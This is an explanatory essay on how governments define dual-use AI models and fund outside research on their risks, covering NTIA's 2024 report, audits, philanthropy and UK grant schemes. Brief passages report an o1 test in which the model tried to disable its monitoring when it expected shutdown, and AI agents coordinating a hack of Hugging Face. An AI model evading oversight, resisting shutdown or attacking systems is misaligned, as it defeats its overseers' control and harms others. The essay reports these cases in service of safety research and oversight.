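# Government funding of outside research on dual-use AI models and on ways to reduce their risks

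## What are dual-use foundation models, and what outside research have governments been urged to fund?

A dual-use foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that could also seriously threaten security, for example by helping people make weapons or break into computer systems. One way governments can find out how dangerous such a model is is to fund external research, meaning work by people employed by neither the funding government nor the model's developer. In its July 2024 report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, urged the federal government to fund external research on both what the models can do and how to reduce their risks.

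### The 2023 definition

The term comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and which appeared in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The definition has five elements:

- The developer trained the model on broad data, as opposed to a narrow specialist collection.
- The model "generally uses self-supervision". In self-supervised training a model learns from raw data without human labels, typically by predicting the next piece of a text and adjusting itself when it is wrong.
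- It contains at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well, or someone could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The definition gives three examples of such risks. A model might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, or escape human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. The words "such as by" introduce the list, so a model could also qualify by posing some other danger. In 2024 NTIA still described loss of control as an "as-yet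 speculative" risk. By August 2026 the Center for American Progress was referring to "numerous recently disclosed rogue model hacking incidents" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

The definition's phrase about easy modification covers a model that lacks a dangerous skill on release but would gain it from a little further training (fine-tuning). A closing sentence also keeps a model within the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against the unsafe use, so a model that refuses every question about pathogens still qualifies if it has the underlying ability.

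Applying the definition requires testing, because a developer's documentation can establish a model's size, training data and intended uses, but not whether the model performs well at dangerous tasks or would after modification. NTIA later wanted the government to fund the kind of evidence that such testing provides.

The parameter count became outdated faster than the rest of the definition. NTIA, which treated "tens of billions" as a minimum of 10 billion, compared two models from Meta. Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and meets the condition. Llama 3 8B, which did not exist when Biden signed the order, has 8 billion and does not meet it, yet it outperforms the larger model on a number of benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). As improvements in architecture and training let developers get the same performance out of fewer parameters, more capable models fall below any fixed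 threshold. NTIA noted that certain biological design tools, which help scientists design things like proteins and DNA sequences, already had only hundreds of millions of parameters. It suggested weighing ten factors, including the computing power used in training, the confidentiality of the training data, the number of people with access and measured performance on particular tasks.

### The terms in use now

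President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises the US Congress. In a further order, Trump told officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

The newer federal term, "covered frontier model", comes from Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold using a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities", and the order itself lists no criteria. The administration completed the accompanying framework for developers in August 2026, but CBS News reported in September that it was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models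 remains hidden*). In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covers. Open-weight models from US companies are reportedly exempt (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

Biden's public definition covered weapons, hacking and loss of control, but the new term's definition depends only on cyber capability. Under the order's wording, a model that could help someone culture a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

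Other definitions have their own gaps. A "frontier model" usually means one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models available, which the Center for American Progress calls a "moving relative benchmark". A model can stop meeting that definition within a year without becoming any less dangerous. California's SB 53 applies to developers whose models took a specified, large amount of computing power to train, and it requires more detailed disclosures from those with annual revenues above $500 million, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025). *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) goes further and proposes writing the rules for large developers instead of for particular models. That may suit a regulator, but a research programme still has to decide which models to test. For that purpose,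 the 2023 wording, without its parameter count, remains more useful than a secret threshold or a company's revenue.

### Open models, closed models and marginal risk

A model's learned parameters are also called its weights, and much of the policy argument is about who holds them. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people use the model through a website or a programming interface. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model.

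NTIA described three consequences of releasing weights. Users can adapt the model to purposes its developer did not intend and remove its safeguards. The developer can no longer monitor how people use the model or withdraw it. Mistral, for instance, released Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. People can also run the model on their own machines, which protects confidential data such as medical records but makes misuse harder to monitor. Developers can also choose a level of openness between the extremes, for example by giving the weights only to vetted researchers. NTIA had asked the public about "gradients" of openness in its call for comments, published in the Federal Register as *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

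A mitigation is any technical or non-technical measure meant to lower the risk from a model. Technical mitigations include filtering dangerous material out of the training data and refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Non-technical mitigations include screening users and restricting the sale of materials needed to make a weapon. Publicly releasing a model's weights weakens some mitigations much more than others. Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, but the rules on buying a controlled chemical still apply.

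Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and information. If a search engine turns up the same instructions, a model that repeats them adds little. Because its task was to advise on open weights in particular, NTIA used a stricter version with three conditions. To count as marginal, a risk had to be:

1. different in size for open-weight models than for closed ones;
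2. greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technology, including smaller AI models and search engines;
3. greater for models still to be released than for the open models already in circulation.

The last condition exists because nobody can recall a model's weights after release, so a restriction works best on models not yet released.

This test is sensible for deciding whether to restrict open weights, but it is a poor measure of overall danger because a risk that open and closed models pose equally scores zero, however large it is. NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. The test also requires evidence that was mostly missing in 2024. Researchers were largely studying models that developers had already released, which provides a baseline but cannot measure in advance what a future release would add.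 NTIA wrote that unless research and monitoring improved, there might be no proof of a risk serious enough to justify restrictions until after the model was released.

### What NTIA recommended

Biden's order asked the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of open-weight models. NTIA invited comments in February 2024, received 332, and announced its conclusions on 30 July in a fact sheet whose title refers to monitoring "but not mandating restrictions" (NTIA, 2024). *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* sets out the three policies NTIA considered: restricting the availability of weights, continuing to evaluate the models and building the capacity to respond, or accepting and even promoting openness.

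NTIA took a middle course, finding that the evidence was not sufficient to conclude either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It added that a ban would reduce the available evidence, since researchers, regulators and civil society would learn less about models they could not examine. To address the risk of waiting for evidence when a release is irreversible, NTIA proposed monitoring closed models, whose abilities tend to appear in open ones months or years later, and measuring that delay, which it called the "policymaking runway".

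The recommended programme has three steps. The government should first collect evidence through audits, disclosure, research, and a portfolio of specific risks with indicators for each. It should then evaluate the evidence by comparing the indicators with thresholds set in advance. If a threshold is crossed and the marginal risks substantially outweigh the benefits, it should restrict access to models or mitigate the risks in some other way.

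An appendix applies this to an imagined case in which a model helps someone build a weapon. Evaluators would rate how much training a person would need to build it with the model's help, from a specialised doctorate down to that of an average adult, and how hard the materials are to get, from a heavily regulated supplier down to a local shop. Each combination in the resulting grid has a set of possible responses. If the person needs a doctorate and the supplier is lightly regulated, the suggested response is to do nothing. If a master's degree is enough and the supplier faces no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. NTIA offered the grid to illustrate the method, not to set real thresholds. No one can place a model in the grid until subject experts have tested it, and NTIA conceded that the government lacked the capacity to monitor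 many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

In a four-sentence passage under the first step, NTIA asks the federal government to support outside research on the risks and benefits of dual-use foundation models. It also says it is important to prioritise research into technical and non-technical ways to mitigate the risks of open-weight models. The only example it names is interpretability, the study of why a model produces the outputs it does. The report's executive summary describes the subject as "present and future capabilities and limitations of specific dual-use foundation models", together with mitigations, which is a harder task because it includes forecasting.

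NTIA named two ways to provide this support. The first is direct research grants, including through the National AI Research Institutes, a federally backed network of research centres. The second is to give this kind of research priority in programmes that allocate computing resources, such as the then-proposed National AI Research Resource.

The passage does not specify an amount of money, a deadline or a responsible agency. It also does not explain how outside researchers would get access to closed models, although NTIA says elsewhere in the report that the government should aim to enable independent access to some of them. The 2026 order includes a much narrower provision, which gave the White House budget office 30 days to determine whether existing grant programmes had money for applicants developing "advanced AI vulnerability detection". Such funding would help to build defensive tools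 but would not, by itself, enable the government to determine what a given model can do.

### Four activities that are easy to confuse

NTIA's first step includes audits, the government's own research and outside research. In public debate, people often conflate these with evaluations that developers buy for themselves. The four differ in who does the work, who pays for it and what it is for.

| Activity | Who does the work | Who pays | Typical question |
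|---|---|---|---|
| Government in-house testing | Government staff | The government | What can this model do? |
| Government-funded outside research | Researchers outside both the government and the developer | The government | What can such models do, and which mitigations work? |
| Audit required by law | An independent auditor | Usually the developer | Does the developer comply with its obligations? |
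| Evaluation bought by a developer | An outside evaluator | The developer | Whatever the contract specifies |

The main US body for in-house testing is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which PBS News, in *AP sources* (2026), describes as an independent division of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was then called CAISI. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI let the Commerce Department's standards institute examine major new models before and after release, but CRS points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) both tests models itself and funds outside research.

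Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year to report on its compliance with the part of the law on safety frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). These frameworks are the developer's own published plans for managing catastrophic risks, and NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) says the audit is meant "to confirm compliance with their own standards". The audit does not have to investigate whether the model itself is dangerous, which is a research question, so a developer with a weak plan could pass while its model remained dangerous.

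Developers can also hire evaluators without a statute requiring it. On 3 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies acted under government pressure, and the arrangement is commonly called an audit, but it is a purchased evaluation because the companies do the hiring.

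Congress is now choosing among some of these models of oversight. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals, each of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would rely on independent verification organisations, which are private assessors. California created a state framework for such organisations in September (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026).

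## Why should governments pay for this research?

NTIA only briefly discusses why public money should fund outside research, and most of the case for it comes from other sources. Advocates argue that firms produce too little safety knowledge because others share its benefits, that developers have a stake in the results of their own tests, that governments need evidence before they regulate, and that some topics have no commercial sponsor. Some of these claims support independent research but don't show that governments have to pay for it.

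### Safety knowledge as a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and its producer cannot easily keep anyone from using it. A published method for filtering dangerous biological information out of training data is one example. Any developer can copy it without paying, and it protects even people who never use AI. A firm that pays for such research captures only part of the benefit, so it tends to do less than would be worthwhile for society. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) applies this reasoning to training data that makes models safer, which each developer has an incentive to leave to others to collect. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) urged governments to fund safety research and technological forecasting as public goods.

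*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that exploratory safety research is likely to be undersupplied, for two reasons. Safety research benefits people who did not pay for it, and most of its costs are fixed and come before there is any result. These are the usual reasons for public research grants. This is an inference from the features of safety research, and nobody has measured the shortfall directly.

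*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) supports part of the argument with a formal model. In it, one company supplies a language model to several competing firms. The supplier first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over the fee for access. The firms add their own safety training and compete for customers. The supplier's training benefits every firm, but the supplier recovers only the share of that benefit it can win in bargaining, so it may invest less than would be best for the market. The competing firms, by contrast, generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. The model covers lower-impact errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and leaves out catastrophic risks. Underinvestment is probably worse for those risks, because most victims of a catastrophe would be outside the market,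 but the model does not establish this.

Companies do pay for some safety research. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training shifts the model towards the answers they prefer. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) notes that the method began as a safety technique but also made models more helpful, which gave companies a commercial reason to develop it. The public-good argument is therefore strongest for research that improves no product and that any rival could copy. The argument also applies between countries, since a government that funds published research pays for knowledge that other governments get free.

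### Developers' stake in their own results

A company that finds its model dangerous may have to delay or restrict a product it has spent heavily to build. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, argue that the companies best placed to monitor the risks of AI in use also have economic and reputational reasons to play down those risks. Only these companies have access to records of how people use their models, reports of safety incidents and results of internal tests.

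*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which grew out of a request by Governor Gavin Newsom, supports the argument with two historical cases. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but the companies emphasised uncertainty in public and supported research organisations that would call for more studies. ExxonMobil's scientists modelled future global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company described such projections as speculative. The report concludes that disclosure is not enough, because companies can distort public understanding even when the evidence is available, and that someone independent has to check their claims.

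Bommasani and colleagues' chapter on transparency distinguishes assessments by the developer, by contractors it hires and by third parties. Third parties have three advantages. Thousands of people are willing to look for risks, far more than any company employs. They come from a wider range of disciplines, institutions and places, so they are more likely to notice what a developer's staff would miss. They also have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. Bommasani and colleagues write that developers alone are "simply inadequate" at fully understanding the technology and its risks.

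The tobacco and oil cases show what an industry can do, but they are not evidence that AI developers are doing the same. The California report cites an unflattering result that OpenAI published about its o1 model. When testers led o1 to believe it would be shut down and its actions were monitored, it tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of cases. Still, outsiders cannot tell what a company has found and not published. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, the average score for information about risk mitigations was 31%.

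This argument shows a need for funding on terms the developer does not set. A charity could provide it, or a law could make companies pay for auditors they do not choose. The case for public funding in particular is that it is, as *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* puts it, "more neutral funding directly accountable to voters". Its neutrality depends on how well the programme protects researchers from the government's own interests.

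### Evidence before regulation

In 2024, NTIA reached no firm conclusion on restricting open weights because it lacked evidence. Research could help a government avoid leaving a dangerous model unrestricted or restricting a safe one. Decision theorists measure this benefit as the value of information, which is how much a decision-maker's expected losses fall when it can act on a test result.

In this example, which uses illustrative figures, a government must decide whether to restrict a model before its release. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case releasing it without restrictions causes harm costing 100 units. A restriction prevents the harm but costs 15 units whether or not the model is dangerous. Without research, the better choice is not to restrict, because that costs 10 units on average (10% of 100), while restricting costs 15.

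Now suppose that researchers develop a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The government restricts the model only if the test flags it. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Test flags the model, government restricts it | Test clears the model, government does not restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Model is dangerous (10%) | 8% chance × 15 = 1.20 | 2% chance × 100 = 2.00 |
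| Model is safe (90%) | 9% chance × 15 = 1.35 | 81% chance × 0 = 0 |

The expected cost is now 4.55 instead of 10, so the government should be willing to pay up to 5.45 units for the test.

If researchers have poor access to models and catch only 40% of the dangerous ones, the expected cost rises to 7.95 and the test is worth 2.05. Poor access therefore reduces the test's value by more than 60%. With these figures, a test that catches a share *s* of dangerous models is worth 8.5*s* − 1.35 units. A test that catches less than about 16% is worth nothing, because even a flagged model is too likely to be safe for a restriction to be worthwhile.

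A larger potential harm does not necessarily make a test more valuable. If the harm were 1,000 units, the government would restrict the model without any test, since the loss from restricting it, 15, is much less than the expected harm of 100. Even if a test that catches 80% of dangerous models cleared this one, a 2.4% chance of danger would remain, for an expected harm of 24, so the government would still restrict it. The test would be worth nothing unless it caught at least about 88% of dangerous models. A test is also worth nothing in this calculation if the government cannot restrict the model, although officials could still use the result to prepare defences.

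The example leaves out time, which matters because a test result can't prevent a release once a developer has published a model's weights. Governments can also use a call for more evidence as an excuse for doing nothing, as the tobacco companies encouraged them to do. Bommasani and colleagues say that governments must often act under uncertainty. They cite the Stern Review, a climate change study for the UK government, which estimated that inaction could cost at least 5% of GDP a year in the long term, compared with about 1% for reducing emissions. Waiting for research is a good reason to delay a decision only when the answer will arrive in time and could change what the government does.

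### Topics without a commercial sponsor

Delaney and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on which topics companies neglect. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by topic, based mainly on their titles and abstracts. Improving human feedback accounted for 39% of the papers, interpretability for 24%, making models robust to unusual or hostile inputs for 13%, and testing for dangerous capabilities for 11%. Only 3% concerned unlearning, or deliberately making a model worse at some dangerous task.

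Companies do not publish everything, so Delaney and colleagues also examined whether each kind of work would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They identified three topics with few or no papers and little prospect of stronger incentives:

- Model organisms of misalignment are simple demonstrations of deception or other worrying behaviour, on which researchers can try out safety techniques. There was one paper.
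- Multi-agent safety deals with risks from interactions between AI systems. There were no papers.
- Safety by design means building systems that are intrinsically safe, for example by proving mathematically that they will behave in certain ways. There were two papers.

The study predicted that these topics might progress slowly without support from governments, philanthropists, academia or civil society. Its data are more than two years old, and a count of papers does not show how much a company spends. But the study was right to draw attention to multi-agent safety. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in 2026.

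Commercial incentives do not explain every gap in research, because academics neglect some of the same topics. Strauss and colleagues examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six leading US universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used a language model to classify the papers and keyword searches to find those on high-stakes uses and effects of AI, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These topics appeared in only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. However, many of them have little to do with weapons or cyberattacks. *Brainrot* (2026), which searched companies' model documentation for keywords, argues that companies overlook addiction and the loss of human skills, but these also have little to do with weapons or cyberattacks.

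*Whose Safety?* (2026), which is more relevant to dual-use models, found that 72% of 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 were about interpretability, attacking models to find weaknesses, or alignment training. Almost 94% relied on automated metrics, about 1% studied people and 0.4% audited a system. But finding out whether a model helps a novice make a weapon ultimately requires an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. Such studies need participants, supervision and often laboratory space, so they cost much more than running a benchmark. A grant programme that simply funds the most popular topics will produce few uplift studies.

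*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence about which work is worth funding. It asked 515 researchers to rate technical topics from a list of 105, and 53 responded. They rated how much solving a problem would reduce the risk of severe harm and whether $10 million over two years would produce significant progress. The top-ranked topic was forecasting how capabilities emerge as models grow. Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks came second, and work on interactions between AI agents also ranked high. Eight other topics scored high on importance but seemed unlikely to make significant progress with $10 million, including securing AI supply chains and drawing out knowledge that a model does not reveal. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programmes lasting several years for these. The rankings are only a rough guide, since each person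 rated a few topics and the top topic's importance score comes from three people.

Research on open-weight models has some commercial support, even though these models earn their developers little directly. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) offers outside researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for the company's model-training service. The credits can pay for fine-tuning experiments, but not for laboratory staff or for recruiting participants.

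### Does philanthropy make public money unnecessary?

Private donors have become much more important since NTIA's recommendation. They gave about $9 million for AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder and the main funder of 80,000 Hours, committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and developing the field. It expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026. One recent grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

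Some of this money already supports the kind of investigation that a government might want to fund. OpenAI brought in the non-profit Redwood Research to help investigate the Hugging Face attack. Redwood was operating on a $36 million grant at the time, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. If private donors supply a public good, government funding has a smaller shortage to fill, so the objection is considerably stronger than it was in 2024.

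But much of the new philanthropic money depends on the success of the companies that the researchers are supposed to scrutinise. Stan cites a projection that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. Anthropic did so on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, via KQED). *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asks what would happen to safety funding if the leading developers lost 80% of their value. Chen suspects that even donors outside those companies have much of their wealth in AI. One person he consulted replied that the funding might also be less valuable in that case. Government budgets are also unstable, but they depend less directly on AI companies' share prices.

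Donors also choose their own priorities. Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, but Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the company expects to keep doing much of its public-benefit work, including safety research, in-house. The fund is for other kinds of giving, so little of it may reach outside safety researchers.

The field is sometimes short of grantmakers rather than money. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world direct AI safety philanthropy, and Coefficient Giving says that a lack of staff time is the main reason it doesn't do more. A new government programme would need some of the same scarce expertise to judge proposals.

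Philanthropy therefore weakens the case for a public programme that funds the same researchers to study the same topics. A funder that can give $160 million to one organisation can also pay for many of the large projects that were once an obvious role for government. But donors cannot change the law, require developers to provide access or clear researchers to use classified information about weapons. Public funding is most useful where the work needs legal authority, where findings must be credible to people who distrust money made from AI, or where donors are unwilling to pay.

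### Other objections

Developers can usually run routine tests on unreleased models sooner than outsiders can. Bommasani and colleagues accept that developers also have the most complete information about their models, and propose to "trust but verify" what they report. Outsiders are more useful for checking developers' conclusions and comparing models from several companies. A technique that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others, so an outside team's finding can help developers it has never worked with.

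A second objection is that companies should pay for research into the risks they create. That is a fair principle, but it doesn't settle who should choose the research. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that developers contribute to projects and the government top up their contributions using a formula called quadratic finance. The formula adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total. If one company gives a project 100 units, the project receives 100, with no top-up. If four companies give 25 each, it receives (5 + 5 + 5 + 5)² = 400, of which the government pays 300. This favors projects that several developers value, so it suits shared technical problems. But a project that every developer would prefer to avoid receives nothing, however valuable it is to the public. A government could instead charge developers a fee and choose the projects independently.

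Public grants may also be too slow. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million grant for an institute to involve mathematicians in AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. A conventional public competition, with a call for proposals and peer review, usually takes months, and the developer may have replaced a model by the time a team is chosen to study it. This is a serious objection to using such competitions for urgent evaluations, but a much weaker one for work that outlasts a single model, such as better methods of measurement, uplift studies that establish a baseline, or the multi-year security programmes that O'Brien and colleagues recommend.

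The hardest objection to dismiss is that the research may speed up dangerous capabilities. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear boundary between safety and capability research. Work on human feedback, for example, advanced both. Forecasting which abilities will emerge with scale, the top-ranked topic in the expert survey, could also help a developer decide what to build next. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how an AI company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the policies Gan tested, committing computing power to safety before anyone knew how well the safety methods would work had little downside, unless the safety work also advanced capability.

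Publicly funded research still carries this risk. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that poorly overseen science funding has subsidised unjustifiably risky research in other fields, and argues that recipients of subsidised computing still need oversight. A funder can reduce the danger by favouring tests and mitigations over methods that make models generally more capable, and by controlling who sees hazardous findings. It should also compare the likely gain in safety with how much the project would add to the capabilities developers are already building. Measuring an existing model's ability to find software flaws probably adds little to that ability, but training a better hacking model to see what is possible may add a great deal.

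## How does public money reach outside researchers?

NTIA named grants and computing resources as two ways to support outside research. Governments also use contracts, directed research programmes, prizes and funds pooled with other donors. These instruments differ in who chooses the question, how soon work can start and who can see the results. The table shows the usual pattern, though individual agreements vary.

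| Instrument | Who sets the question | Who owns and may publish the results | Time to an award | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open grant | The researcher, within the funder's priorities | Usually the researcher | Two months at best, often half a year | New methods, and questions that officials have not thought of |
| Contract or tender | The government | Whoever the contract names; the government may keep results private | Several months | Tests that a regulator needs |
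| Directed programme | A programme director, who divides a technical goal among teams | Usually the teams | Months to choose teams, then years of work | Long engineering problems with several parts |
| Prize | The organiser, who fixes the goal and the scoring | Whoever the contest rules name | Most money comes after the contest, which can take years | Goals that judges can measure |
| Pooled fund | The researcher, within priorities the funders share | Depends on which funder pays | Several months | Fields that several funders want to build up |
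| Computing resources | The researcher | Usually the researcher | Depends on the supply of machines | Experiments too large for a university's own computers |

### One application to the Challenge Fund

UK AISI's first grant scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, concerned risks that arise when AI spreads through hospitals, financial markets and energy grids. UK AISI ran the scheme with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder, according to the *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (AISI, 2024). UK AISI selected 20 projects and then closed the scheme to applications.

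The Challenge Fund, which opened on 5 March 2025, is closer to what NTIA had in mind because it covers cyberattacks, misuse and the safeguards against them. It had £5 million to give out, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. Researchers at universities and non-profits in any country could apply for between £50,000 and £200,000. The steps below come from UK AISI's *Grants* page.

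1. The applicant submits an eligibility statement and an expression of interest, which is a short outline of the project. UK AISI aims to shortlist within two to four weeks.
2. A shortlisted applicant works with a research sponsor, a member of UK AISI's staff, to turn the outline into a full application. This typically takes two weeks.
3. UK AISI decides within four weeks of receiving the full application.
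4. Both sides sign a grant agreement and hold a first meeting within two weeks of signing. The official listing of the fund, published by AISI (2025), allows four weeks.
5. UK AISI pays monthly in arrears, once the researchers have reported on their milestones.

If UK AISI meets every target, applicants get a decision eight to ten weeks after sending their first outline. That is slow compared with the 12 days Coefficient Giving took to approve one grant, but fast for a government. Most of the speed comes from letting researchers apply at any time, instead of by an annual deadline, and from rejecting weak proposals before applicants write a full budget. The process is still too slow for testing a model in the last weeks before its release.

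The sponsor's help is most useful to a team that has never written a government proposal. But the sponsor also decides whether to fund the work, so applicants have a strong reason to take its advice. Although UK AISI welcomes ideas outside its priority areas, a proposal may well shift towards those areas during two weeks of joint editing. Applicants must also show that the research would not happen without the grant. This condition is sensible because philanthropists now fund so much of the field, but a confident applicant can always claim to meet it.

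Payment is the hardest step for small organisations. At first the fund paid only once a project was complete. Three months in, after receiving over a hundred applications, UK AISI switched to monthly payments, partly to ease cash flow for smaller groups. Recipients still have to cover their costs before the fund reimburses them. UK AISI will consider a single advance payment only in exceptional circumstances.

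Recipients of grants from UK AISI's Challenge Fund may wait a long time for their money. Under a template grant agreement from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), UK AISI's parent department, a recipient first pays its own costs in full and then claims the money by the tenth working day of the following month. DSIT pays within 30 days of approving the claim. DSIT wrote this template for its grants under another UK AISI fund, the Alignment Project, so the Challenge Fund's terms may differ.

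Suppose a £200,000 project on these terms starts on 1 March and spends evenly over six months. The money for March could arrive in the middle of May, by which time the team has spent about £83,000. Under the fund's original rule, the team would have had to cover the whole £200,000. A university can cover a sum like that, but a non-profit with three employees might need a loan. The template requires recipients to get DSIT's written consent before borrowing in connection with the grant.

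### What the grant agreement allows

The template gives the researcher ownership of everything the project produces. The government receives a permanent, free, worldwide licence to use the material to support other projects, and "use" includes publishing it and selling products that contain it. So the researcher can release the work but cannot stop the government from releasing it.

No clause requires approval before a researcher publishes. The template even lists the cost of publishing and publicising results among the expenses that a research grant can cover, along with giving evidence to parliamentary committees. Lobbying is not an allowable expense. However, three provisions could still restrain a cautious researcher:

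- Recipients need written consent to disclose confidential information that belongs to the department. The definition of confidential information includes "any information developed by the Parties" during the project. Since the researcher owns the project's outputs, this probably does not cover ordinary results, but the wording leaves room for argument over anything that government staff helped to develop.
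- DSIT can suspend the grant or demand repayment if an employee of the recipient "brings the Authority into disrepute". The template does not exempt accurate criticism.
- The department can change the scope or the amount of a grant by giving reasonable written notice, and either side can end the agreement with 30 working days' notice. Recipients may not change the funded activities themselves.

The last of these probably matters most in day-to-day work. If a team testing one safeguard finds a worse flaw in another, it needs the department's agreement before spending grant money on the new problem.

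When prospective applicants asked about publication, UK AISI answered in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that any restrictions would be settled "on a case-by-case basis", depending on the funder and the project. It told applicants to check before disseminating results and said that the terms were typically not negotiable. Some restriction is reasonable, since a paper on defeating a model's safeguards against weapons questions could help someone misuse the model. But the standard terms contain no procedure for deciding which findings are too hazardous to publish, so a researcher should settle the matter in writing before signing.

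### Pooled funds

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with £15 million. Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and the fund's stated purpose is to develop ways to reduce the risks from systems that do not. It is a pooled fund, in which several donors share one selection process. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

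The funders listed on UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* site fall into three groups:

- **Public bodies and publicly funded institutes:** UK AISI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, Australia's AI Safety Institute, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).
- **AI and cloud companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.
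- **Philanthropies and investors:** Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund and Sympatico Ventures.

Selection followed the same two stages as the Challenge Fund, but with a fixed deadline. UK AISI reported in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, about one in eight, and funded 60 of those. If the whole £27 million went to those 60 projects, the average grant was about £450,000, more than twice the Challenge Fund's maximum.

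Research sponsors judged the outlines on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity. They then coached the shortlisted teams but did not sit on the panel that assessed full applications, which UK AISI said was to avoid "advocacy bias". This separation protects the final decision but gives less protection to the roughly 700 applicants who failed at the first stage, where a sponsor's judgement counted most and UK AISI gave no individual feedback.

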